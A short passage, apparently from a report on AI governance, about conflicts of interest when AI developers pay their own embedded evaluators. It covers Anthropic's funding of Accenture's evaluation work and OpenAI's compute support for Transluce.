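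Paying an evaluator raises the older worry about independence. Anthropic's other evaluators include Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI. Accenture began as the consulting side of Andersen, Enron's auditor, and separated from it in 2000. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for its pilot but covers the computing costs. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.
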